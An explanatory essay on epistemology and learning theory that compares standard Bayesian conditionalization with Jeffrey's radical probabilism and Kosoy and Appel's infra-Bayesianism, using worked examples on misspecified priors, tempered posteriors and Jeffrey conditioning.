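# Radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism: two alternatives to standard Bayesian updating

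## Standard Bayesian updating and what each approach changes

Bayesian epistemology is the part of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and asks how strong a person's beliefs should be and how they should change with new evidence. In the standard version, a rational agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and revises it by one rule after each observation. Radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed over the second half of the twentieth century, keeps the single distribution but drops the rule. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has an update rule similar to the standard one but does not represent an agent's beliefs with a single distribution.

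### Credences and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms for credences. One is probabilism, the norm that credences should obey the probability axioms. For a finite list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, this means that a person's credences in them should be non-negative and add up to 1, and that her credence in any proposition should equal the sum of her credences in the possibilities where it is true.

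The other norm is about learning, and it needs the notion of a conditional credence, the credence a person has in A on the supposition that E is true. The usual formula is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

which makes sense so long as P(E) is above zero. Conditionalization is the norm that after learning E, and nothing more, a person's new credence in A should be her old P(A | E).

The encyclopedia's example is the eclipse of 29 May 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun deflecting starlight, as Einstein had predicted. Let H be general relativity and E the deflection. Since H implies E, there are only three possibilities. Give an astronomer some made-up starting credences:

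| | H and E | not-H and E | not-H and not-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After learning E | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Learning E rules out the last possibility, so she sets its probability to 0. The other two add up to 0.5, so she doubles them to make the total 1. Her credence in H is now 0.4, which matches the formula's result of 0.2/0.5. If she had thought the deflection much less likely (say 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75), the same steps would have raised her credence in H from 0.2 to 0.8. This fits the common idea that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more when the result is surprising.

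The odds between the two surviving possibilities are 2 to 3 both before and after the news. E is true in both, so learning E seems to be no reason to favour either. Much of the dispute over radical probabilism is about this assumption.

The two norms leave the starting credences, or prior, almost entirely open. Suppose a biologist sees a hundred ravens and all of them are black. Her prior determines whether she should become more confident that the next one will be black. If she began by treating the colour of each raven as an independent toss of a fair coin, her credence is still 0.5 after the hundredth bird, and she has broken neither norm. Subjective Bayesians hold that a person may start from any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add norms, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities when there is no reason to do otherwise.

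### What a Dutch book shows

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is about betting, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. It assumes that a person with credence 0.75 in A will pay up to 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by her own credences, that together guarantee her a loss.

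The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. She buys a ticket on A for 75 dollars and a ticket on not-A for 30, each of which pays 100 dollars if it wins. Exactly one will win, so she spends 105 dollars to receive 100. Credences that add up to less than 1 also lead to a sure loss if she is willing to sell at her own prices. With 0.60 and 0.30, she sells both tickets for a total of 90 dollars and then has to pay out 100. With 0.75 and 0.25, neither buying nor selling both tickets loses her money.

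Some people find this argument unconvincing. Someone who hates gambling may refuse good bets while being very confident, so the link between credence and betting is looser than the argument needs. Losing money also looks like a practical fault, when the question was about belief. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce offered a replacement based on distance from the truth instead of money. One measure of a credence's error is the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. By this measure, the incoherent pair 0.75 and 0.30 has a total error of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 has 0.15125 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is slightly more accurate in both cases, so an agent with the incoherent pair could have known in advance that she was less accurate than she needed to be.

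Both arguments concern credences a person holds at the same moment. The agent with 0.75 and 0.30 buys her two tickets at the same time. Someone else might have credences of 0.75 and 0.25 on Monday and 0.10 and 0.90 on Tuesday, having learned nothing overnight. She is coherent on both days, and no bookie can use the two-ticket trick on her on either day.

### From one time to the next

Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that the probability axioms don't require conditionalization. Suppose a person has credence p in "A and B" and credence q in B, and then learns that B is true. Her conditional credence in A given B was already p/q before she learned this, and nothing in the axioms requires her new credence in A to equal it. Bayes' theorem doesn't require it either, since the theorem follows from the axioms and the definition of conditional probability, and only relates probabilities within one distribution.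 Conditionalization relates distributions at two different times, so it needs a separate argument. David Lewis found one in the 1970s, a Dutch book argument with bets at different times, but radical probabilists deny that it proves as much as people have taken it to prove.

Jeffrey (1926–2002) objected instead that conditionalization applies only to evidence that a person has come to believe for certain, and he doubted that such evidence exists. C. I. Lewis had written in 1946 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey replied that it is "probabilities all the way down". From the 1980s onwards, the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed much of the formal structure for this outlook, including a version that starts with coherence over time and derives coherence at a single time from it.

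Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, brought these ideas to a new audience in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). He uses Jeffrey's term "dogmatic probabilism" for the opposing view, which holds that every rational change of belief is a conditionalization, and breaks that view into five assumptions.

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. Static rationality: at any one time, its beliefs obey the probability axioms.
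3. Empiricism: its only reasons for changing its beliefs are observations, meaning propositions that it learns.
4. Dogmatism of perception: once it has learned an observation, it believes it with probability 1.
5. Rigidity: observing E leaves its credences conditional on E as they were.

Dynamic belief only sets the scene, by allowing for one distribution P₁ before the observation and another, P₂, after it. The other four give conditionalization. For any proposition A and observation E:

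- By static rationality, P₂(A) = P₂(A and E) + P₂(A and not-E).
- By dogmatism of perception, P₂(E) = 1, so the last term is 0 and P₂(A) = P₂(A | E).
- By rigidity, P₂(A | E) = P₁(A | E), and therefore P₂(A) = P₁(A | E).

That settles what happens when the agent observes something. Empiricism then excludes every other kind of change, so conditionalization is all there is.

### What radical probabilism drops

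Radical probabilists keep dynamic belief and static rationality but reject the other three assumptions. Rejecting dogmatism of perception lets the astronomer end up only 90% sure of the deflection if the photographic plates are blurred. Rejecting rigidity lets her credence in H given E change if the result makes her reconsider how well general relativity explains it. Rejecting empiricism means she can change her credence in H after a month of calculations, even if she has observed nothing new.

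Demski thinks the main break with standard Bayesianism is dropping rigidity and empiricism, because without them a rational update can change credences in almost any way, short of raising one from zero. He finds uncertain evidence less interesting, and a radical probabilist can still allow credences of exactly 1. His motive is logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not finished computing what follows from its beliefs. For example, a reasoner might run a quick heuristic and conclude that some large number is very probably prime. Its credence has changed for a good reason, without any observation of the outside world. Demski writes that he can't imagine being very interested in the theory without cases like this. Jeffrey arrived at radical probabilism without them, by refusing assumptions he saw no reason to accept.

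Demski replaces the three rejected assumptions with a single requirement that no bookie can make a Dutch book against the agent's beliefs as they change. This rules out, for instance, expecting one's own credence to be higher next week without raising it now. An agent who conditionalizes on every observation can still meet the requirement, so radical probabilism generalises the standard theory.

### What infra-Bayesianism drops

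On Demski's list, infra-Bayesianism instead departs from static rationality. The agent's beliefs at a given time no longer assign a single probability to each proposition.

Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, and Kosoy set out infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020. Appel wrote the text and filled in the proofs, and Kosoy supplied nearly all of the ideas and theorems. Kosoy had worked in software engineering for over 15 years and had turned to AI alignment in about 2015 (Filan, 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*). The problem she addresses comes from AI. A learning agent is usually simpler than the world it has to act in, so the truth may not be among its hypotheses, but the standard guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that it is.

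Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis be incomplete. Suppose an agent watching an endless string of 0s and 1s has noticed that every second bit is a 0. A standard Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit, including the ones that show no pattern. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions on which every second bit is certain to be 0. Across this set, the probability that the eighth bit is 0 is always 1, but the probability that the seventh bit is 0 takes every value from 0 to 1, so the agent has no opinion about the seventh bit. The agent picks the option whose worst expected result over the set is best.

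Infra-Bayesianism keeps a recognisable form of updating. Appel and Kosoy describe two steps, removing what the observation excludes and then rescaling what is left, much as the astronomer did. But they found that sets of ordinary probability distributions do not contain enough information for this to work, so they had to add more structure. Their introduction now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete, and it refers beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

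### Is any of this still Bayesian?

Demski considers radical probabilism a form of Bayesianism. He was tempted to call it non-Bayesian because it rejects Bayesian updates, but he thinks the central idea of Bayesianism is that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief. In his view, a theory that frees those degrees of belief from a fixed rule is, if anything, more subjectivist than the orthodox one.

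Kosoy sees infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of Bayesian and frequentist ideas. Frequentists define a probability as the limit of a frequency, so their definition gives no probability when there is no limit. For example, a coin's running proportion of heads might drift between one third and two thirds forever. Kosoy suggests using the whole range from one third to two thirds in place of a single probability. She keeps priors and updates from the Bayesian approach.

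Richard Ngo, who argues against Bayesianism on different grounds in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), thinks it isn't crucial whether radical probabilism counts as a variant of Bayesianism or a rival to it. That seems right, as long as it is clear which assumption radical probabilism drops.

Statisticians already use the term "post-Bayes", which could describe both theories, for other work. The Post-Bayes seminar series, which began in 2025, covers generalised Bayes, methods that resample from predictions, and PAC-Bayes (theory about how well learned predictors generalise). *Post-Bayesian Beliefs* (Knoblauch, 2026) lists the assumptions that this work tries to do without: that the statistical model is correct, that the prior expresses the statistician's real uncertainty, and that a computer can calculate the posterior (the distribution after updating on the data).

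The standard example is the Gibbs posterior. In the form that *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives, the statistician multiplies the prior on each parameter value θ by

exp(−η L(D, θ)),

where L measures how badly θ fits the data D and η, the learning rate, controls how much the data count. If L is minus the logarithm of the likelihood and η is 1, this is ordinary Bayes. Suppose that two hypotheses start level and the data are four times as probable on one as on the other. Ordinary Bayes moves the favoured one to 0.8. With η at one half, the ratio of 4 shrinks to its square root, 2, and the favoured hypothesis gets only 0.67. A statistician who distrusts the model may well want that caution.

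Statisticians disagree about how far this departs from Bayes. The seminar's organisers place such posteriors outside Bayesian epistemology, while *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) presents the field as keeping the Bayesian philosophy intact. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) notes that a generalised posterior need not come from conditioning any joint model of data and parameters, but that with additive losses and a fixed learning rate it is the same whether the data arrive in pieces or all at once. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (2026) treats the posterior as a belief only when the loss is logarithmic, and otherwise as a coherent way of choosing a randomised decision rule. This gives some support to the organisers' view.

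Kosoy and Appel share the worry about wrong models. But a statistician who uses a Gibbs posterior still computes a single distribution from the data by a fixed formula. Radical probabilists give up the fixed formula, and infra-Bayesians give up the single distribution. Nobody seems to have applied the term "post-Bayesian" to these two approaches together.

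## When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses, called its hypothesis class, each of which gives a probability to every way the observations could turn out. The learner divides its credence among the hypotheses and conditionalizes on what it observes. To predict, it averages the hypotheses' probabilities, weighting each hypothesis by its current credence. The biologist who treated each raven's colour as the toss of a fair coin had only one hypothesis in her class, so no number of black ravens could change her mind.

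Realizability is the assumption that the process that produces the observations is in the hypothesis class and has a prior credence above zero. It is also called the grain-of-truth assumption, since any credence above zero is enough. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the prior "misspecified" when this assumption fails.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

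David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. It applies to two probability distributions, P and Q, over infinite sequences of observations, when every event with a probability above zero under Q also has one under P. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition, called absolute continuity, as agreement on what events are possible. When both distributions are conditioned on the first n observations, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event goes to 0 as n grows, with probability 1 under Q.

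If P and Q are two people's priors, this is a theorem about how opinions merge. If Q is the true process and P is the learner's prior, it is a theorem about learning the truth. Realizability supplies the condition it needs, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, explain. If the learner's prior credence in the true hypothesis H* is a, then for every event A

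P(A) ≥ a × H*(A).

With a at 0.01, the learner's probability for any event is at least a hundredth of the true one.

This bound shows why bad predictions can't go on forever. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner started with a credence of 0.01 that it is, but keeps giving heads a probability of 0.6. It then gives one head and one tail, in a given order, a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the true probability is 0.25. If heads and tails come up equally often, the learner's probability for the whole sequence falls by 4% relative to the true one every two flips. After 226 flips it would be less than a hundredth of the true probability, which the bound rules out, so the learner's predictions must improve before then.

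The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* follows Zₙ, the ratio of the probability Q gives to the first n observations to the probability P gives them. It uses absolute continuity twice. First, absolute continuity ensures that a ratio Z exists for the complete infinite sequence and that Zₙ is the expected value of Z under P given the data so far, so Zₙ converges to Z. Second, it carries the result from P to Q, since whatever has probability 1 under P then also has probability 1 under Q. Without absolute continuity, merging can fail completely. If P gives some event probability 1 and Q gives it 0, no finite amount of data to which both give positive probability will change either number.

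A grain of truth is sufficient for good predictions but not always necessary. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives each exact bias a credence of zero, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover a coin with a bias of exactly 0.65. She will still learn the bias, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. QuantEcon simulated 600 flips of such a coin for two learners, who initially gave heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. By the end, both were within 0.02 of 0.65. In a case like this, the true bias is normally counted among the hypotheses.

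Joseph Doob proved a related theorem in 1949, about identifying the truth instead of predicting well. As Bruinsma, Foong and Turner explain in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (2021), it shows that the posterior very often concentrates on the true value of an unknown quantity if the data come from the learner's model. A learner can predict well without identifying the truth, because two hypotheses may agree about everything still to come. Gelb's post notes that a learner can also predict well as long as it keeps to its policy and still be wrong about what would have happened under another.

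### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

*Radical Probabilism* gives a simple example of what can happen without realizability. A learner has two hypotheses about a coin, that its probability of landing heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. The learner starts with credence 1/2 in each, but the coin is in fact fair.

Each head is twice as probable on the 2/3 hypothesis as on the other, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2/3. Each tail halves them. After any number of flips, the odds are therefore

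2^(heads − tails) to 1.

With a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, the learner's credence in each hypothesis is back at 1/2, and the next flip moves it by 1/6, so the credences never settle.

After 100 flips, a typical lead is 10, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1. After 10,000 flips, a typical lead is about 100, which gives odds of 2^100 to 1. The learner is therefore almost certain of one of two false hypotheses most of the time, and every so often it switches to being almost certain of the other. Its first prediction was correct, since the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, so it would have predicted better by ignoring the data.

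Demski imagines a defender of standard updating who gives zero credence to the coin being fair, and so doesn't mind how his method would behave if it were. But the learner has to use its method in the real world, where the coin may be fair even if the prior excludes that possibility. A better reply for the defender is that a Bayesian doesn't need the truth among the hypotheses, as long as one of them is better than the rest. That is correct for this coin. If the hypotheses also included a bias of 0.6, which is closer to the truth than 1/3 or 2/3, the learner would settle on it. With only the original two, which are equally far from the truth, it goes back and forth. Radical probabilists consider this failure to settle irrational in itself.

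### Laplace's rule and the doubling runs

It might seem that the learner just needs more hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession is what follows from including every bias and starting with even credence over all of them. After h heads in n flips, the credence that the next flip is heads is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Every hypothesis in the class treats the flips as independent, so none is true. Laplace's rule still settles at a probability of 1/2 for heads. The learner misses the pattern, but it is never confident of the wrong outcome.

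Gelb's post compares this with a sequence of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last.

| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Laplace's rule | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | heads 6/9 = 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails 11/17 = 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads 22/33 = 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | tails 43/65 = 0.66 | 64 heads |

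At the end of every run, the learner is about two-thirds confident of the outcome that is about to stop occurring. It takes about a third of the next run to get back to 1/2, so the periods in which it leans the wrong way keep getting longer. Its long-run average logarithmic score is still no worse than that of someone who always says 1/2. But a bettor who knows the pattern can buy a dollar ticket on heads for 35 cents just before 16 heads in a row.

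A prior that includes more hypotheses handles this particular sequence well. Suppose the learner assigns credence 0.01 to the doubling pattern and 0.99 to Laplace's assumptions. On those assumptions, the first 15 flips have a probability of 1 in 48,048, while the doubling pattern makes them certain. The learner's credence in the pattern is therefore above 0.99 before the 16 heads begin.

Adding one pattern to the prior still leaves out others. In *Radical Probabilism*, the runs of heads and tails grow in powers of five. After 5 heads, 25 tails and 125 heads, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.83, just before a run of 625 tails. Demski isn't sure who would win if one side kept inventing sequences and the other kept adding them to the prior. He cites a theorem, with many caveats, that no computable prior guarantees convergence once the observations are rich enough to include logical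 combinations of one another. The theorem might not apply to Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable hypothesis but is not itself computable. No real reasoner can carry it out, for the same reason.

### Why the truth may not fit in the class

A learner predicting coin flips can never give positive prior credence to a process that works out the learner's credence for each flip and then produces the outcome the learner thinks less likely. The learner never gives more than 1/2 to what actually happens, so its probability for the first seven flips is at most 1/128. If it had started with a credence of 0.01 in this process, that probability would have to be at least 0.01, which is more than 1/128. Longer sequences rule out every smaller credence above zero in the same way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1963, and Sterkenburg and de Heide cite him among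 others for the claim that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory.

The process has to do everything the learner does, and a little more, to produce its sequence. Gelb's post calls the general problem irreflexivity. A learner cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the learner itself, and a world that contains the learner and anything else takes more. The post quotes Kosoy's complaint that Bayesian agents are dogmatically certain that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are.

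The same thing happens when two agents try to predict each other. If Ann has a perfect model of Bob, and Bob has a perfect model of Ann, then Bob's model of Ann contains a perfect model of Bob. Demski's example is rock-paper-scissors, where each player wants to anticipate what the other expects and then do something else. According to Miller and Sanchirico, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used Blackwell and Dubins's theorem in 1993 to argue that the players in a repeated game will eventually agree about its future course. That conclusion requires absolute continuity, which may not hold when players are trying to outguess each other. They might still do reasonably well by treating each other's moves as random, with a probability of 1/3 for each, in the same way that Laplace's rule works reasonably well for the alternating coin.

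A commenter on Gelb's post objects that learning the truth may not require the ability to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. No known method computes either function efficiently for large networks. But a learner who can choose which network to ask about can identify the function by asking about a network of ten points that are all joined to one another. The first function returns 10 and the second returns 1. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of hypotheses and not on how hard each one is to compute.

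Kosoy replies that this is true but mostly irrelevant. She thinks that, outside contrived examples, a class is rarely feasible to learn if some of its members are infeasible to evaluate. We need learning algorithms because there is so much we don't know, so the class has to be broad and mostly uninformative. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could write down such a class that is also feasible to learn and includes an exact description of the universe, though she offers no proof. The example is also weaker than it looks, because even after identifying the function, the learner still can't work out its value for a large, tangled network. It knows the truth but can't use it to make predictions. Kosoy's own solution is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

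### Adding hypotheses later

If the class can't include everything at the start, perhaps the learner can add hypotheses later. Standard conditionalization doesn't allow this, because a hypothesis outside the class has a credence of zero and no observation can raise that credence.

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that allows new hypotheses to be added. Their example is a food inspector who assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes with salmonella and a dirty one 20%. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. If she began with equal credences, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. But even a dirty kitchen would produce this result just once in 3,125 times, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated.

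To make room for such thoughts, Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the formulated hypotheses is true. When the inspector thinks of the possibility that the strips are contaminated, she takes this new hypothesis out of the catch-all, along with some of the catch-all's prior credence. If the new hypothesis ends up with credence p, she multiplies her credence in each of the old ones by 1 − p, which preserves their ratios. If she had given the new hypothesis the same prior as the others, it would now be 3,125 times as credible as the dirty-kitchen hypothesis.

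The catch-all gives no definite probability to any observation, so the inspector can't calculate with it. In the version that Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer, she therefore reasons as if one of the hypotheses she has formulated is true, and returns to the catch-all only when she needs a new hypothesis.

Sterkenburg and de Heide found that a learner of this kind is sure to converge on the truth once somebody has proposed it if the number of new hypotheses is finite, but not if new ones keep coming forever. Suppose that a coin is fair and that the learner already has this hypothesis. After 20 flips, somebody proposes a new hypothesis on which those 20 outcomes were certain and the next flip is likely to go a particular way. The 20 outcomes have a probability of about one in a million if the coin is fair. So even if the new hypothesis's prior credence is only a hundred-thousandth of the fair-coin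 hypothesis's, it ends up about ten times as credible. Somebody who keeps doing this, and waits longer each time to make up for the catch-all's shrinking credence, can keep spoiling the learner's predictions forever.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's fix is to treat each new hypothesis as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. The hypothesis then gets no credit for fitting old data, and the learner's predictions for the next observation do converge once the truth is among the hypotheses. But the inspector's five positive tests would no longer support the theory that her strips are contaminated, although they are the reason she thought of it. The fix also requires someone to propose the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide don't address where new hypotheses come from, and a truth too complex for the learner to represent will never be among them.

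Philosophers and economists study a more general version of this problem, called "awareness growth", in which a person comes to consider a proposition she had never thought of. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) describes one view on which new possibilities appear alongside the old ones, and another on which the person divides an old possibility into finer ones. The second view requires her to have had a catch-all to divide. Critics object that any particular credence in something so vague is uniquely hard to justify. De Canson replies that nobody should be certain about what they haven't observed, so everyone needs a catch-all, and that credences in it are no harder to justify than others.

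Theorists also disagree about what should happen to the old credences. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" keeps the ratios between them fixed, much as Wenmackers and Romeijn do. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue against this as a general rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose someone thinks her friend is equally likely to be at home or at work, and then it first occurs to her that today may be a public holiday. She should now think home is more likely than work. If even the ratios can change, it is hard to see what general formula could give her new credences.

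### Giving the data less weight

Tempering keeps the same hypothesis class but uses a Gibbs posterior with a learning rate η below 1. The argument for tempering is that standard updating can fail even when one hypothesis is clearly the best, which is exactly when Demski's defender expected it to succeed.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed such a problem. The task was to predict a number Y from a number X. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew X at random between −1 and 1 and let Y be pure noise around zero. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The learner's hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. They included the flat line Y = 0, which had substantial prior credence and gave the best possible predictions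 of Y.

With 100 data points, about 50 of them at zero, the standard posterior gave a curve that wiggled to fit the noise. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of a single input, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data increased. The points at zero caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the line that the learner should have found. When they were left out, standard updating did very well. When they were included, updating still did well if η was about 0.4. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chose this value from the data by checking how well the learner would have predicted each point from the ones before it. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian means did not reduce it nearly enough.

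This happens because a Bayesian predicts with an average of many hypotheses, which can behave very differently from any one of them. Here, the average gave the data a higher probability than the flat line did, so the standard posterior did fine by the logarithmic score. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend it to anyone who cares about that score. It did badly by squared error, which is what someone fitting a curve usually cares about. They showed this by simulation, not proof, and say that whether it happens with real data needs further study. The 2017 journal version adds that the standard theorems about learning with a wrong model don't apply to their model.

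Tempering helps less with the two coins. For the fair coin with hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3, an η of 0.4 reduces the odds after a lead of 10 from 1,024 to 1 to 16 to 1. But the lead still returns to zero infinitely often, so the credences never settle. They would settle if η fell as the data grew. If η is n to the power of −0.6 after n flips, then after 10,000 flips a lead of 100 gives odds of only 1.3 to 1, while a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time gives about 10,000 to 1. But the learner would have to reweight all its old flips after each new one.

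Tempering barely helps with the doubling runs. With η = 0.4, the learner's credence in tails after 15 flips is 5/8 instead of 11/17, and the difference shrinks as the runs get longer. None of the learner's hypotheses about the coin's bias describes these runs, and changing η doesn't add one that describes them.

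## Updating on uncertain evidence

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey describes someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She gets the impression that it is green, but it might be blue or, very improbably, violet. Her credences in green, blue and violet were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 before she looked, and are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 afterwards. She could not have reached the new credences by conditionalizing on any proposition about the colour. For example, conditionalizing on "green" would make her certain of green, and conditionalizing on "not violet" would put green and blue at 0.5 each.

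### Whether anything has to be certain

C. I. Lewis would have said that she did learn something for certain, though not about the cloth itself. On his view, a claim is probable only in relation to evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it needs further evidence, and Lewis thought this chain had to end in something certain, such as how things look to a person at the time.

Jeffrey doubted that anyone could state a proposition that the observer is certain of and that is detailed enough for conditionalizing on it to lead to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. In a passage quoted in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026), he writes that the best we can do is describe the experience's effect on the observer by stating her new credences. *Radical Probabilism* goes through some candidate propositions in an imagined dialogue about a similar cloth. The observer may be certain that she had some experience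 or other, but that is no reason to favour one colour. The pattern of light on her retinas would be a reason, but she doesn't know it in detail, and the nerves that carry the signal onwards are noisy.

Jeffrey also denied that she has to derive her new credences from evidence. He thought that the stimulation of her eyes causes them without being a reason for them, much as an irritated nose causes a sneeze. If he is right, Lewis's regress does not arise. But Jeffrey then has little to say about whether she responded well to what she saw.

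### Jeffrey conditioning

Suppose she also wants to know whether this is the cloth her sister lost (H). Her credence in H is 0.9 if the cloth is green, 0.5 if it is blue and 0.1 if it is violet. The candlelight gave her information about the colour but not about how the colour bears on H, so rigidity should hold for each colour, meaning that these three conditional credences stay the same.

The rule follows from rigidity and the probability axioms. Let E₁ to Eₙ be a partition, which is a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. By the axioms, her new credence in H is

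P₂(H) = P₂(H | E₁) × P₂(E₁) + … + P₂(H | Eₙ) × P₂(Eₙ).

By rigidity, each P₂(H | Eᵢ) equals the old P₁(H | Eᵢ). Therefore

P₂(H) = P₁(H | E₁) × P₂(E₁) + … + P₁(H | Eₙ) × P₂(Eₙ).

This is Jeffrey conditioning. Her credence in H was 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.46. It is now 0.63 + 0.125 + 0.005 = 0.76.

Conditionalization is the special case in which the partition is E and not-E, and E gets a new credence of 1. The term for not-E is then 0, which leaves P₂(H) = P₁(H | E). If E gets 0.9 instead, the new credence in H is nine tenths of the way from P₁(H | not-E) to P₁(H | E).

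Yablo shows why this is useful with an example adapted from Frank Ramsey. A man vaguely remembers falling off a horse on his fifth birthday, but he may be remembering his fear that he would fall. If the memory is of a fall, he fell, and if it is of the fear, the chance that he fell is 0.2. As the memory becomes clearer, his credence that it is of a fall rises from 0.55 to 0.77 and then 0.99, and Jeffrey conditioning raises his credence that he fell from 0.64 to 0.82 and then 0.99. If he could only conditionalize on the memory, he would have to keep his original credence of 0.1 until the memory was perfectly clear.

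### Two updates in either order

The order of updates can matter in Jeffrey conditioning, whereas conditionalizing on two propositions gives the same result in either order. In this example from *Radical Probabilism*, an agent first sets her credence in B to 60% and then her credence in A to 60%. The figures are percentages.

| | A and B | B only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
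| Set P(B) to 60% | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Then set P(A) to 60% | 41.54 | 20 | 18.46 | 20 |

If she starts with A instead, she gets a different table.

| | A and B | B only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Set P(A) to 60% | 36 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Then set P(B) to 60% | 41.54 | 18.46 | 20 | 20 |

A and B tend to be true together, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. In the first table, the update on A raises B from 60% to 61.54%. In the second, B ends at exactly 60% and A at 61.54%.

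According to Demski, Jeffrey saw this as a fault and used such examples to argue for virtual evidence. The agent updates as if she had learned some evidence E, although E is not among the propositions she has credences in. She needs only the ratio of P(E given B) to P(E given not-B). (Demski's post writes these the other way round, as the probability of B given E.) If the ratio is 3:2, she multiplies her credence in each possibility where B is true by 3, multiplies the others by 2, and rescales them all to total 100%. With the same starting credences, she again gets 36%, 24%, 16% and 24%.

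She then does the same for A. In total, she has multiplied "A and B" by 9, "B only" and "A only" by 6, and "neither" by 4. The result is about 43, 19, 19 and 19. She would have got the same result by updating on A first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Virtual evidence makes it convenient to combine the opinions of experts whose methods one doesn't understand. Demski imagines a person who wonders whether an ancient artefact came from Earth or from aliens. Her prior odds are 3:1 for Earth. A metallurgist reports that his test results are four times as likely if it came from Earth, and an anthropologist thinks the style is twice as likely if it came from aliens. She multiplies 3 by 4 and divides by 2 to get odds of 6:1 for Earth. If she had adopted each expert's credence as her own, the second expert's credence would have replaced the first's.

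The computer scientist Judea Pearl also preferred virtual evidence to Jeffrey's rule. According to *Radical Probabilism*, he argued that using Jeffrey's rule requires judging whether rigidity holds, while using virtual evidence requires judging whether the new evidence is independent of the earlier evidence, which he thought was easier in practice. He gave a case where rigidity fails and a careless Jeffrey update gives nonsense, but virtual evidence gives the right answer. Demski admits that the meaning of independence is a bit murky when the evidence isn't a proposition.

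### Is order dependence a fault?

Hartry Field in 1978, Frank Döring in 1999 and several philosophers in between worried that order dependence counts against Jeffrey's rule. Marc Lange replied in 2000 that the critics had reversed the order of the credence values, not the order of the experiences. In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Jonathan Weisberg explains Lange's point with a jellybean seen in dim light. A first glance raises your credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. If you swap the numbers, the first glance raises your credence from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second lowers it to 0.8. These are not the same two glances in reverse order, because the second is now evidence against red and neither of the original glances was.

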